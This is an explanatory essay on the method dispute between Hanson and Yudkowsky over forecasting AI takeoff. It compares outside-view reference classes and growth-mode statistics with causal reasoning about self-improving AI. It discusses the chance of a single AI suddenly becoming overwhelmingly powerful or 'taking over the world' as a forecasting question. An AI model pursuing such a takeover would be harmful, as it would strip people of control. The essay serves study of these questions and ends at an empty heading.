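# Outside Views and Causal Models in Forecasting AI Takeoff: The Hanson–Yudkowsky Dispute over Method

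## The 2008 debate and two ways of forecasting

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated what would happen once machines became as intelligent as people, and how anyone could forecast it. They argued mostly in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their subject was takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff may be fast or slow, and it may happen in one place or across the whole economy. "Foom" is slang for a takeoff in which a single AI or project grows from unimportant to overwhelmingly powerful in a short time. If AI made the entire world economy grow many times faster, with thousands of firms sharing the gains, the takeoff would be fast but would not be a foom.

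On 18 November, in the post "Setting the Stage", Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He read Yudkowsky as giving more than 10%. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprinted the post with a short reply from Yudkowsky, who credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good and did not dispute the 10%. Because both figures are bounds, the odds differ by at least a factor of eleven (1 to 99 against 1 to 9), and possibly by much more.

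Before he came to the odds, Hanson listed seven things on which the two of them seemed to agree:

1. Machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, and it deserves thought now.
2. There are two feasible routes to it. People could write it by hand, with a few big insights and many small ones, or they could build emulations, computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would.
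3. It will more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far does not point strongly to the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insight, probability above all, can be powerful next to trend-fitting and crude analogy.
6. Long-run historical trends are suggestive about the future, but not strongly so.
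7. Somebody should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly", which for Yudkowsky meant benevolent in its final goals and its behaviour.

The points about mathematics and trends narrow the dispute over method. Hanson granted that theory can beat curve-fitting and, by his account, Yudkowsky granted that long trends are some evidence. They differed modestly over which route would succeed first, with Hanson expecting emulation and Yudkowsky hand-coding. Hanson attributed the gap between 1% and 10% to a difference in which concepts each man trusted. He relied on concepts from economists who study growth, and he thought Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that few other people had yet tried.

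### How the debate ran

Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in California. Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the gains to itself, and expand into other industries once it can dominate most of them. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he offered the nearest real case he knew, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968 and lost most of its funding a few years later. Yudkowsky set out his views on forecasting on 18 November, the same day Hanson gave his odds.

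The book by Hanson and Yudkowsky contains 55 posts from the exchange, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. It also includes the transcript of a second, in-person debate. According to a page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, that debate took place at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014.

### Kahneman's committee

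People usually discuss the methodological half of the debate in terms of the "inside view" and the "outside view", a distinction that comes from psychology. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman traces it to an embarrassment of his own. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write it. The team met on Friday afternoons for about a year, outlined the syllabus and finished a couple of chapters. One Friday he asked everybody to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand in a complete draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two.

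He then asked Seymour Fox, a dean of education and curriculum expert who had just written down an estimate in the same range, how other teams had fared from this stage onward. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team a little below average. After a few minutes of aimless debate, the team carried on as before. The book was ready eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it. An earlier account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, quoted in the post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, sets the story in 1976 and describes the members as having professional expertise in the logic of forecasting.

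The committee had taken the inside view, which means forecasting a case by modelling its own parts and causes. It considered how many chapters it had to write and how long the first two had taken, then added a few months for safety. Taking the outside view means starting from how similar past cases turned out, without considering the particulars of the case. The set of similar cases is the reference class (here, other teams that wrote a curriculum from scratch), and a base rate is how often some outcome occurred within it (here, 40% gave up). Kahneman treats the outside view as a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts. To guess the height of a woman in New York, for example, one begins with the average for women in the city and revises it upward on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team.

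Kahneman admits that one story proves little. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman calls it a fluke that the seven-to-ten-year forecast came out right and says it should not count as evidence for the method. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) told an audience of technology executives that he was struck that Fox had all the information in his head and still wrote down two years. His caution that choosing the reference class involves many difficulties, and that the curriculum happened to be an easy case, matters a good deal for AI.

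### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, separated "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about outcomes in similar cases. People neglect distributional information, which leads to what they called the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take even when many past ones ran late. Part of the explanation is that planners picture the steps one by one and overlook the combined chance of a delay. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but with ten independent hazards at 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%.

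Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who handed one in before the records stopped had predicted 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their own date. Asked to suppose that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, they predicted 48.6 days on average, and just over half took longer than their own worst-case prediction. The original predictions correlated with actual completion times at 0.77, so the inside view ranked the students fairly well by speed but greatly underestimated how long they would take.

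In a second study, the same authors asked students about ordinary tasks, such as writing essays or fixing a bicycle. The students predicted that schoolwork would take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. They were 74% sure of finishing by the dates they predicted, but 37% did. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About three quarters of their remarks were about the future, nearly all of them describing plans that went well, and 7% were about past experience. *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, cites research that found the same bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

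The fourth of the 1994 experiments bears most directly on whether an outside view helps. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled the same thing, worked out what finishing date it implied for the tutorial, and described a plausible way they might end up finishing then.

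| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled it and linked it to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling past tasks did almost nothing to reduce the students' optimism. Linking those memories to the new task removed it, but individual predictions missed by as much as before, with errors in both directions instead of one. The students remembered typically finishing about a day before a deadline, and if they had simply predicted the same for the new task, they would have been far too pessimistic on average. Some optimism was therefore warranted, though slightly less than they had.

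Yudkowsky had himself recommended the outside view for everyday planning more than a year before the debate, in his post *Planning Fallacy*. It cites another study by Buehler's group, in which only 45% of students finished by the date they had been 99% certain of meeting. He advised asking how long similar projects had taken and accepting the answer, however long, without adjusting for special reasons why this one should go faster. He limited this advice to projects broadly similar to a class of earlier ones. He also thought it would not work for failures on the scale of Denver's airport, which opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget.

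### Reference-class forecasting, step by step

Large construction projects are, as it happens, where governments adopted the method. Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, a planning researcher then at Aalborg University, describes a procedure that he had drawn up with the consultancy Cowi for the UK Department for Transport. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new one.
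2. Find how the outcomes in that class were distributed, from credible data on enough projects.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and read off the forecast.

The reference class for roads contained 172 finished projects. The cost overrun was 10% or less in 40% of them and 32% or less in 80%. Suppose planners estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million. If they accept only a one-in-five chance of going over budget, they add 32% and ask for £132 million. If they accept even odds, they add 15% and ask for £115 million. The calculation uses no information about the soil, the route or the contractor. For rail, the corresponding uplifts are 57% and 40%, because rail projects have overrun by more.

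The method adjusts for a project's particulars only at the end, and it restricts downward adjustments. According to Flyvbjerg, managers may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the projects in the class. In the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the last step includes adjusting for whether the project is more or less risky than others in its class, and any downward correction should pass a critical test of objectivity. The 2006 paper also gives an Edinburgh example. The promoters of a tram line had a base cost of £255 million and had added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million for 50% certainty of staying within budget and £400 million for 80% certainty. Arup found little justification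 for going lower.

Conventional forecasts were clearly bad. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over seventy years. He blames some of this on promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval, so the figures do not measure honest optimism alone. None of the several hundred forecasts behind his earlier studies used a reference class, so his data show how far the old method missed but do not directly test whether the new one would miss by less. For that he relies on psychologists' experiments. The tram was still unfinished in 2006, so Arup's £400 million estimate could not yet be compared with an actual cost.

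Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a gentler correction, which keeps the expert's intuition but pulls it toward the average. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while novels of that type sell 4,000 on average. If the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. With no predictive skill, the editor should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated this method systematically and that its forecasts would hardly ever be more extreme than every outcome seen before. They argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional, and that in most situations the errors outweigh the benefit.

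### Many similar, finished cases

The theses, the road budgets and the novels each provided many finished cases of the same kind, with outcomes that could be counted. Such cases also matter when people judge their own certainty. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, with ranges that held about as often as they claimed. They make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon find out whether it was right.

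Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the method, acknowledged that some problems lack this structure. They called many forecasting problems "essentially unique", such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia, where an expert has only the particulars to go on. They also noted that changing what one predicts can create a usable class, since development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare by cost but quite easy to compare by percentage overrun. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with "non-routine" projects, by which he means projects that are new to their planners, such as a city's first metro, but that have been done many times elsewhere. He concedes that the right class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that a method based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes.

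Forecasters have no past AI takeoffs to compare against. The closest substitute Hanson could offer was a short series of past jumps in growth rates, perhaps four of them. Yudkowsky answered that even a steady series is a poor guide once the causes behind it change.

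## Hanson's case for forecasting with tested concepts

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, worried that forecasts like Hanson's relied on "surface" rather than "deep" reasoning. Hanson found these labels unhelpful. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson (2008) argued that comparing two things requires an abstraction, a concept that keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest, and that modeling causes does too. He thought an abstraction should be judged by whether the features it keeps help answer the question being asked.

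### The hammer

Hanson used a hammer as his example. To calculate how much energy it delivers, one needs its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy that goes into recoil, but not the other details of its shape and materials. The cost of carrying it in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass, while someone deciding whether to hang it on a wall looks at its texture and colour balance. To predict when powered hammers will replace it, one compares the two tools' cost, weight and use of human energy.

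Suppose a mask and a hammer have about the same texture and colours. This similarity is superficial if the question is how hard the hammer would be to carry around, but deep if the question is how it would look on the wall. Hanson concluded that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose of the comparison.

He granted that the creation of machine minds will differ in its details from everything before it, but argued that people use abstractions to compare things that differ. He claimed that research on innovation and economic growth supplies suitable abstractions, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds.

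Yudkowsky replied on 20 November that "volume and mass" was an incomplete answer even for the tool kit. A thin ten-foot pin has little volume or mass but would be very annoying to carry. People notice this by picturing someone trying to fit it into the bag, so they already use a causal picture when they choose their abstractions. Hanson answered that people always make sense of new things with concepts they collected from old ones, and that his own concepts were not an arbitrary list of past events.

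The pin example is a fair objection to the hammer list. It weakens Hanson's wider position less, because he counted causal modelling as one of many ways to reason with abstractions and did not object to it as such. He restated the point in a later comment under the LessWrong post *Outside view as conversation-halter*, where he called the inside and outside views a continuum and said the key issue was how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are.

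### Test near, apply far

Hanson explained how to ground an abstraction in a post of 3 December, "Test Near, Apply Far". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, could handle topics in the distant future. He said they could, but that these were the wrong topics for testing whether the markets work. A good test requires many similar forecasts over a short time, and forecasts of the same things by other methods for comparison.

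He gave two more examples. Someone with a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their great leaps should check it against ordinary flashes of insight, because we know so little about a handful of geniuses. Someone who explains the huge voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter should ask where nearby one might find or make some. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. New theories and concepts are far too easy to generate, and nearly any of them can fit a subject about which little is known. He therefore wanted to vet them where data are plentiful and apply the ones that worked to distant subjects.

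Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the advent of human intelligence using only abstractions that somebody could have tested before it happened. Hanson answered that it is very hard to say what evidence an observer at the time would have had, and that some possible observers may not have had enough to do a decent job. This is a large concession, because by Hanson's own account a forecaster can follow his rule carefully and still be unprepared for the kind of event at issue. He could still say that an observer who broke the rule would have had no way to choose among an enormous number of possible concepts.

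### Why he trusted growth economics

Hanson's confidence in growth economics followed from this rule. He understood Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up in the growth of a mostly autonomous system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Economists had studied systems that fit this description for decades, and Hanson said that thousands of researchers had vetted their concepts by trying to use them. By contrast, he considered Yudkowsky's concept of optimization power new and untested.

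*Economics of the Singularity* (2008), an article Hanson wrote for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, sets out what he drew from the field. By "singularity" he meant an abrupt departure from earlier trends, followed by much faster change. He argued that most technology has many parts, so even a large gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little. Computers had doubled their power for the price every couple of years, he noted, yet people using word processors barely noticed each new generation. He added that most gains come a little at a time, from the people who build and use things. Large systems should therefore improve smoothly, and the world economy, as the largest, should improve most smoothly. Hanson found no acceleration in the historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003 that he could attribute to a particular technology.

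A few very rare innovations had nonetheless changed the growth rate itself. Hanson used economic concepts to ask what could do so again. Improving one small sector would not be enough. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the capital cost of manufacturing, which was under 10% of US output. Human labour was a better candidate, since about two thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, growth would speed up for three reasons:

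- Firms could make new workers much faster than parents and schools can.
- The cost of those workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which had long dropped faster than the economy grew.
- More people and machines would use and study computers, and computers would improve faster as a result.

Hanson pointed out that this forecast did not depend on how quickly machines became more intelligent. He predicted a dramatic acceleration of the whole economy without any theory of how a mind improves itself, using ideas that economists already applied to cars and saddle makers. He expected the machines to be emulations of human brains, but the argument applies to any machine about as capable as a person at most jobs.

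### From past speed-ups to a forecast

He had taken a more purely statistical route a little earlier, in June 2008. Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, complained that nearly everyone who wrote on the subject imagined details, and asked how far one could get from the record of past transitions alone. With the numbers he gave in IEEE Spectrum, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Choose the class of events. Hanson took the times when growth jumped suddenly to a faster, steady rate. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200.
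2. Measure how fast each era grew. In 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people. That is a factor of 400, or between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took a little under 250,000 years. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15.
3. Compare the eras. Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 60 times faster again under industry.
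4. Assume that the next jump will be of similar size. Hanson concluded that the world economy would come to double every week to every month.
5. Assume that eras last for similar numbers of doublings. Hunting lasted for nine, farming for seven, and industry had already had ten by 2008, so the next jump looked overdue. If industry instead lasts as long as the era of brain growth, which had 16 doublings, the jump comes in about 2075.

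The change would also be quick, because each earlier transition took much less time than the old economy needed to double. If the next one were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold.

The arithmetic in step 4 doesn't quite work. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, but divided by 60 it is three months. Step 5 has the same problem, since six more doublings at fifteen years each would last until about 2100. The published figures probably come from an older, more elaborate model that Hanson (1998) developed in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* and revised in May 2000.

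That model covers two million years of world output with 54 data points. It treats the economy as a combination of growth modes, eras of steady exponential growth, and joins an old mode *x* to a new mode *y* by the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). The power *a* sets how abruptly the new mode replaces the old. At *a* = 1 the two add up, a very large *a* means an instant switch, and an *a* near zero means an extremely slow one. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson took this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labour and replaced it, while industry and farming helped each other.

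In the model, the changeover is so slow that the Industrial Revolution was still under way in 2000. Industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, and economists observed 15 years because old and new growth were mixed for so long. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives roughly five weeks and nine days, close to the range Hanson published. His forecast therefore seems to assume that growth was still accelerating toward a six-year doubling, although he wrote in the same IEEE Spectrum article that Maddison's data offered little support for recent acceleration. World output later took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

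### How firm the numbers are

Hanson's forecasts varied considerably as he changed the model and assumptions. He announced an early version in June 1998 in the online message *Long-Run Growth Trends*.

| Version | When the next mode arrives | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 message | Within about 50 years | 1 month to 4 years |
| 2000, plain sum of four modes | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | About 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |
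| 2000, preferred model, counting doublings of the whole economy | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| 2000, preferred model, counting doublings of the leading mode alone | 2067, 2075 or 2120 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| 2008 article | Overdue, or about 2075 | 1 week to 1 month |

Each date or doubling time in the rows for 2000 comes from assuming that the next transition copies one particular past transition. Some of the dates had passed before Hanson wrote the paper. He called the transition "overdue", but the passed dates could just as well mean that eras don't last for a fixed number of doublings. He suggested that they might, because a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size.

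Hanson also checked what the models would have forecast using only data up to 1900. The plain sum of four modes forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The model he preferred forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the changeover to industry to around 2060, rather than 2020 as it did with the full data. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. The check is a weak test of the method, because the industrial mode was already in the data by 1900, whereas forecasting the coming century requires foreseeing a new mode.

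The sample is tiny however one counts it. Only two of the transitions are between human economies, and the range of 60 to 250 comes from those two. For an earlier era, Hanson used brain size as a substitute for economic output, and he admitted that the two were not directly comparable. He was fairly open about these limits. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode within a century. He later remarked that the printed opening of his 2008 article, in which he "expected" such a change, was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had "may".

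Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series didn't continue, because the next exponential was too fast or too slow or wasn't an exponential at all. Hanson put the probability of that at between about 1/4 and 1/2, which he said would be only one or two bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads is one bit of surprise, and two heads in a row is two.

It is also unclear whether the growth modes pass Hanson's own test. Economists use exponential growth and doubling times constantly, and many writers had informally described history as a series of stages. But Hanson wrote in 2000 that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled long-run history as a sequence of exponential modes. Twenty years later Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, still called the model "sui generis". Hanson's forecast therefore relied on a combination of tested concepts that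 was largely his own.

Roodman used much the same history with a different abstraction. In his model, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, subject to random shocks, so farming and industry become fluctuations around one accelerating curve. Fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, the model has the growth rate rising by a little under half with each doubling of output, and the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman noted that infinite output is physically impossible, and took the projection as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Hanson had tried a simpler curve of this type in 2000 but preferred his own model, in which growth jumps in steps, because the curve had an average error of 10%, against under 2% for the steps, and reached infinity in 2004. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point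 toward a singularity* objected that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, did not measure quality of fit systematically. Both models count as outside views, but Roodman's implies that the growth rate would rise gradually before a takeoff, while Hanson's implies that it would stay flat until it jumped.

### What this implies about a single AI

None of the growth figures identifies who would own the growth. An economy that doubles every month could consist of thousands of firms or of one machine. To get from the speed of a takeoff to whether it would be local, Hanson needed a separate trend, and in *Outside View of Singularity* he proposed one. Early adopters of each new growth mode did gain an advantage, but the advantage seemed to have shrunk with each transition. He suggested three reasons:

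- Fewer generations now fit into one doubling of the economy. If rivals need some fixed fraction of a doubling time to catch up, the leaders have fewer generations in which to multiply.
- People have become better at sharing information. When they could not share it, a new insight spread mainly because those who had it displaced those who didn't.
- Competitors depend on each other more. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders.

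He therefore expected only moderate inequality in the next transition, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He conceded that the argument from generations is sensitive to changes in generation length, and software can copy itself very quickly. He considered the trends in sharing and interdependence fairly robust. A commenter on the post doubted that sharing would carry over. The commenter wrote that others could copy farming and industrial methods by looking at them, but a developer can keep an AI's code on its own server, where it is extremely hard to reverse engineer.

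In a reply to Yudkowsky that June, Hanson called his growth forecast unconditional, meaning that it applied to the next big innovation, whatever that turned out to be. He did not claim that every innovation would bring the same growth rate, and he was rather uncertain about which innovations would bring which rates. The forecast therefore cannot give the growth rate to expect if the next innovation is an AI that rewrites itself. Hanson thought that his estimate and Yudkowsky's were not yet obviously in conflict, since neither of them had claimed that such an AI would come next.

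Little of Hanson's confidence that a single hand-coded AI would not suddenly take over came from the series of growth modes. In November he gave the series at least a one-in-four chance of breaking, but he put the chance of such a takeover below 1%. Even if every such takeover counted as a break, he must have believed that fewer than one break in 25 would take that form. That belief has to rest on the trend toward smaller early advantages and on the economists' finding that large systems improve smoothly.

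## Yudkowsky's case for reasoning from causes when causes change

Yudkowsky never offered a growth rate to set against Hanson's. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. Yudkowsky wrote that this surprised him, because he had never thought the theory ought to produce numbers. When he was younger, he had used Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, to predict when computers would match the hardware of the human brain. He gave this up after deciding that how much hardware an AI needs depends on how clever its designers are, and from then on he made only qualitative forecasts.

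*The Weak Inside View* gives his reasons for this restraint, though he admitted he had partly worked them out after reaching the conclusion. He divided forecasting problems into three kinds and gave each its own method.

| What the problem is like | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every part behaves predictably, though nobody has seen the whole before | Calculate the outcome exactly from the parts | The path of the first Moon rocket |
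| Many past cases had similar causes, and planners tend to be too optimistic | Take the outside view, and ignore reasons why this time should go better | When a team will finish a textbook |
| The underlying causes have changed | Picture the causes, and draw only loose conclusions where the support is lopsided | Technical progress once machines that think far faster than people do the research |

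He called the method in the last row the weak inside view because it supports only weak conclusions. It let him say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time would halve. He doubted that even a perfect reasoner could predict how long an AI would take to solve a problem, since that may depend on features of the solutions that nobody has explored yet.

Yudkowsky did not think the weak inside view was a good method in general. He thought it was worth using only because the outside view stops working when the causes change. In a June 2008 comment to Hanson, he ranked the three methods by how much uncertainty they leave, with exact calculation leaving the least, the outside view more, and loose causal reasoning the most.

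### Moore's law with faster engineers

Hanson kept asking what Yudkowsky meant by "surface" reasoning. Yudkowsky answered that he became suspicious when somebody extended a pattern at one level across a change in the level below, which produces the pattern. Moore's law is a pattern in chips, and the level below it is human engineers, whose neurons had run at the same speed throughout. In 2008 he would not have bet against somebody who extended the trend to 2015, because the same sort of people would still be designing the chips. Even then the trend might fail, just as house prices had fallen after a long rise without any great change in what drives them.

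The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it much further. His graphs ran past the point at which $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Computers that powerful would presumably be designing the chips.

If the researchers thought a million times faster than people, they would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. If computing speed still doubled every eighteen months, it would rise about a hundredfold in ten years, during which the researchers would do ten million years of thinking. Yudkowsky found this implausible. He expected progress to speed up, but he did not claim to know by how much, or whether it would still be exponential. It might quickly reach the limits of physics and stop.

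In 2013 he worked through a deliberately naive calculation. Computers double in speed in eighteen months. If the researchers run on those computers, they now think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … is 36, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. One can also let the researchers speed up continuously. Let *s* be the time they have experienced and *t* the time on the calendar, both measured in units of the time computing originally took to grow by a factor of *e* (about 26 months). Then d*s*/d*t* = *e*ˢ, so *s* = −ln(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Speed becomes infinite after 26 months instead of 36 only because the researchers get their faster computers sooner.

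Yudkowsky did not believe either version as a forecast. He used the calculation to show that the old trend would continue only if chips became harder to improve at about the same rate as researchers became faster, starting about when machines took over the research. When he asked Kurzweil about this in 2001, Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the difficulty might rise that way, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should.

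### Two ways to predict that hemlock kills

Hanson answered talk of "deep" and "surface" by saying that all reasoning uses abstractions. Yudkowsky thought this blurred the difference between grouping things because they look alike and grouping them because one understands how they work. He gave two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to note that other people who drank it died. The other is to know that hemlock contains coniine, which, given Socrates's biochemistry, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. A chemist could predict this from experience with other organic molecules, without ever having seen anybody drink hemlock.

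Both methods predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. But for an animal that nobody has ever seen eat hemlock, we can't use the record of human deaths to make a prediction until we decide whether the animal is similar enough to a human. Chemistry can help us decide that.

In a comment to Hanson the day before, Yudkowsky had said that a causal model can predict something unlike anything before it, provided that the thing consists of familiar parts in a new arrangement. Chemists had tested their ideas about molecules on an enormous number of cases, so the hemlock prediction would pass Hanson's own rule of testing concepts nearby before applying them far away. Nobody in 2008 had a comparable list of the parts of a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's main candidate for the common ingredient was optimization power, a measure of how small a target a process can hit, and it had no such record of testing.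 The hemlock example is good evidence that causal models can go beyond past cases when people understand the parts, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the parts of an AI well enough.

### Plato and the house of Hades

In June 2008, Hanson's growth forecast provoked Yudkowsky into writing *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue that contains much of the same argument. It starts from an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*: sleeping and waking come from each other, and death is the opposite of life as sleep is of waking, so the living must come from the dead, and souls must exist in the house of Hades. In Yudkowsky's version, a character called Plato defends this as an outside view, and an invented character called Phaecrinon objects.

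Phaecrinon says that life and death differ from sleep and waking. Plato answers that managers of late software projects also insist that their case is different. Phaecrinon replies that Kahneman's cases were nearly as alike as flips of one coin, and asks how engineers could land a craft on the Moon when nobody had done it before. Plato reasonably answers that engineers have a long record of accurate calculation, so the outside view itself supports trusting them, and that without such a record we have only the outside view.

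Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the outside view has limits. He is right, but Plato's exception is for methods with a record of success, and loose reasoning about unprecedented events has none. When Plato asks how well such reasoning has done historically, Phaecrinon's only example is engineers building first prototypes, and he concedes that they understand their parts very precisely.

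Phaecrinon's argument about the choice of reference class is stronger. He asks why life should not be compared with a candle, which burns out and does not relight the next day. Plato thinks it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, since people are weak at birth, strong in their prime and weak again in old age, like the Sun over a day. Neither can show which comparison is right. Phaecrinon argues that evidence could at least settle a disagreement about causes. Yudkowsky ends the dialogue with Plato's reply that people who settle such a disagreement might agree on a folly, and that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view.

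One commenter that June thought that exchangeability justifies an outside view, meaning that shuffling the cases would not change one's forecast, given what one knows about them. The commenter saw no justification for either an outside or an inside view of rare and complicated events. Phaecrinon also allows that some problems may not be solvable by either method.

Hanson, annoyed, asked in the comments whether any social scientists were left to respond to the suggestion that their analyses were no better than Plato's analogy. Yudkowsky answered that he accepted the economics as an account of human economies and doubted only that it extended to machine minds. He cited the probability rule that two claims together can't be more likely than the less likely of them alone, so an argument that joins a sound principle to a doubtful comparison is no more reliable than the comparison. That is correct,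 but it also applies to his own forecast, which needs both a sound causal model and the assumption that the model leaves out nothing important.

The two also disagreed about whether the causes would really change. Yudkowsky named four things, any one of which he thought enough to rule out inferring AI's growth rate from the economy's:

- An AI that can improve every part of itself, including the parts that do the improving.
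- Thought at the speed of transistors.
- Manufacturing with molecular precision.
- Minds that can build other minds and choose what they want.

Hanson replied that people had always found better ways to improve things and had slowly gained precision in manufacturing too. He saw these developments as further steps in an old process. The level-crossing test can't settle the disagreement, because a forecaster has to decide that the lower level has changed before applying the test.

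### An analogy that did better than expected

Yudkowsky's favourite example of reasoning by resemblance came from AI. Some researchers had expected neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected nerve cells, to become intelligent because the brain is also a mass of connected parts. In *Failure by Analogy*, another post from 2008, he asked why they compared their programs to a human brain and not to an earthworm's. He had written that June that a computer chip adds numbers because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that it would, and that it would work just as well if nobody had ever seen an abacus. He added that nobody would succeed in designing an AI unless they could explain, without referring to the brain, how it would produce intelligence.

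A commenter on *Failure by Analogy* defended a more modest use of analogy, as a source of guesses to test. Birds flap their wings, the commenter argued, so flapping is a good thing to try on a flying machine, as long as nobody assumes that it will work.

This has held up better than Yudkowsky's position. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and nobody can prove what they will do the way a chip designer can prove that a chip will add correctly. He was right that resemblance to a brain was not enough, since the networks also needed far more data and computing power. But his claim about what designers would have to understand was itself a loose, qualitative conclusion drawn from thinking about causes, and he was very sure of it.

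### The Lucas critique

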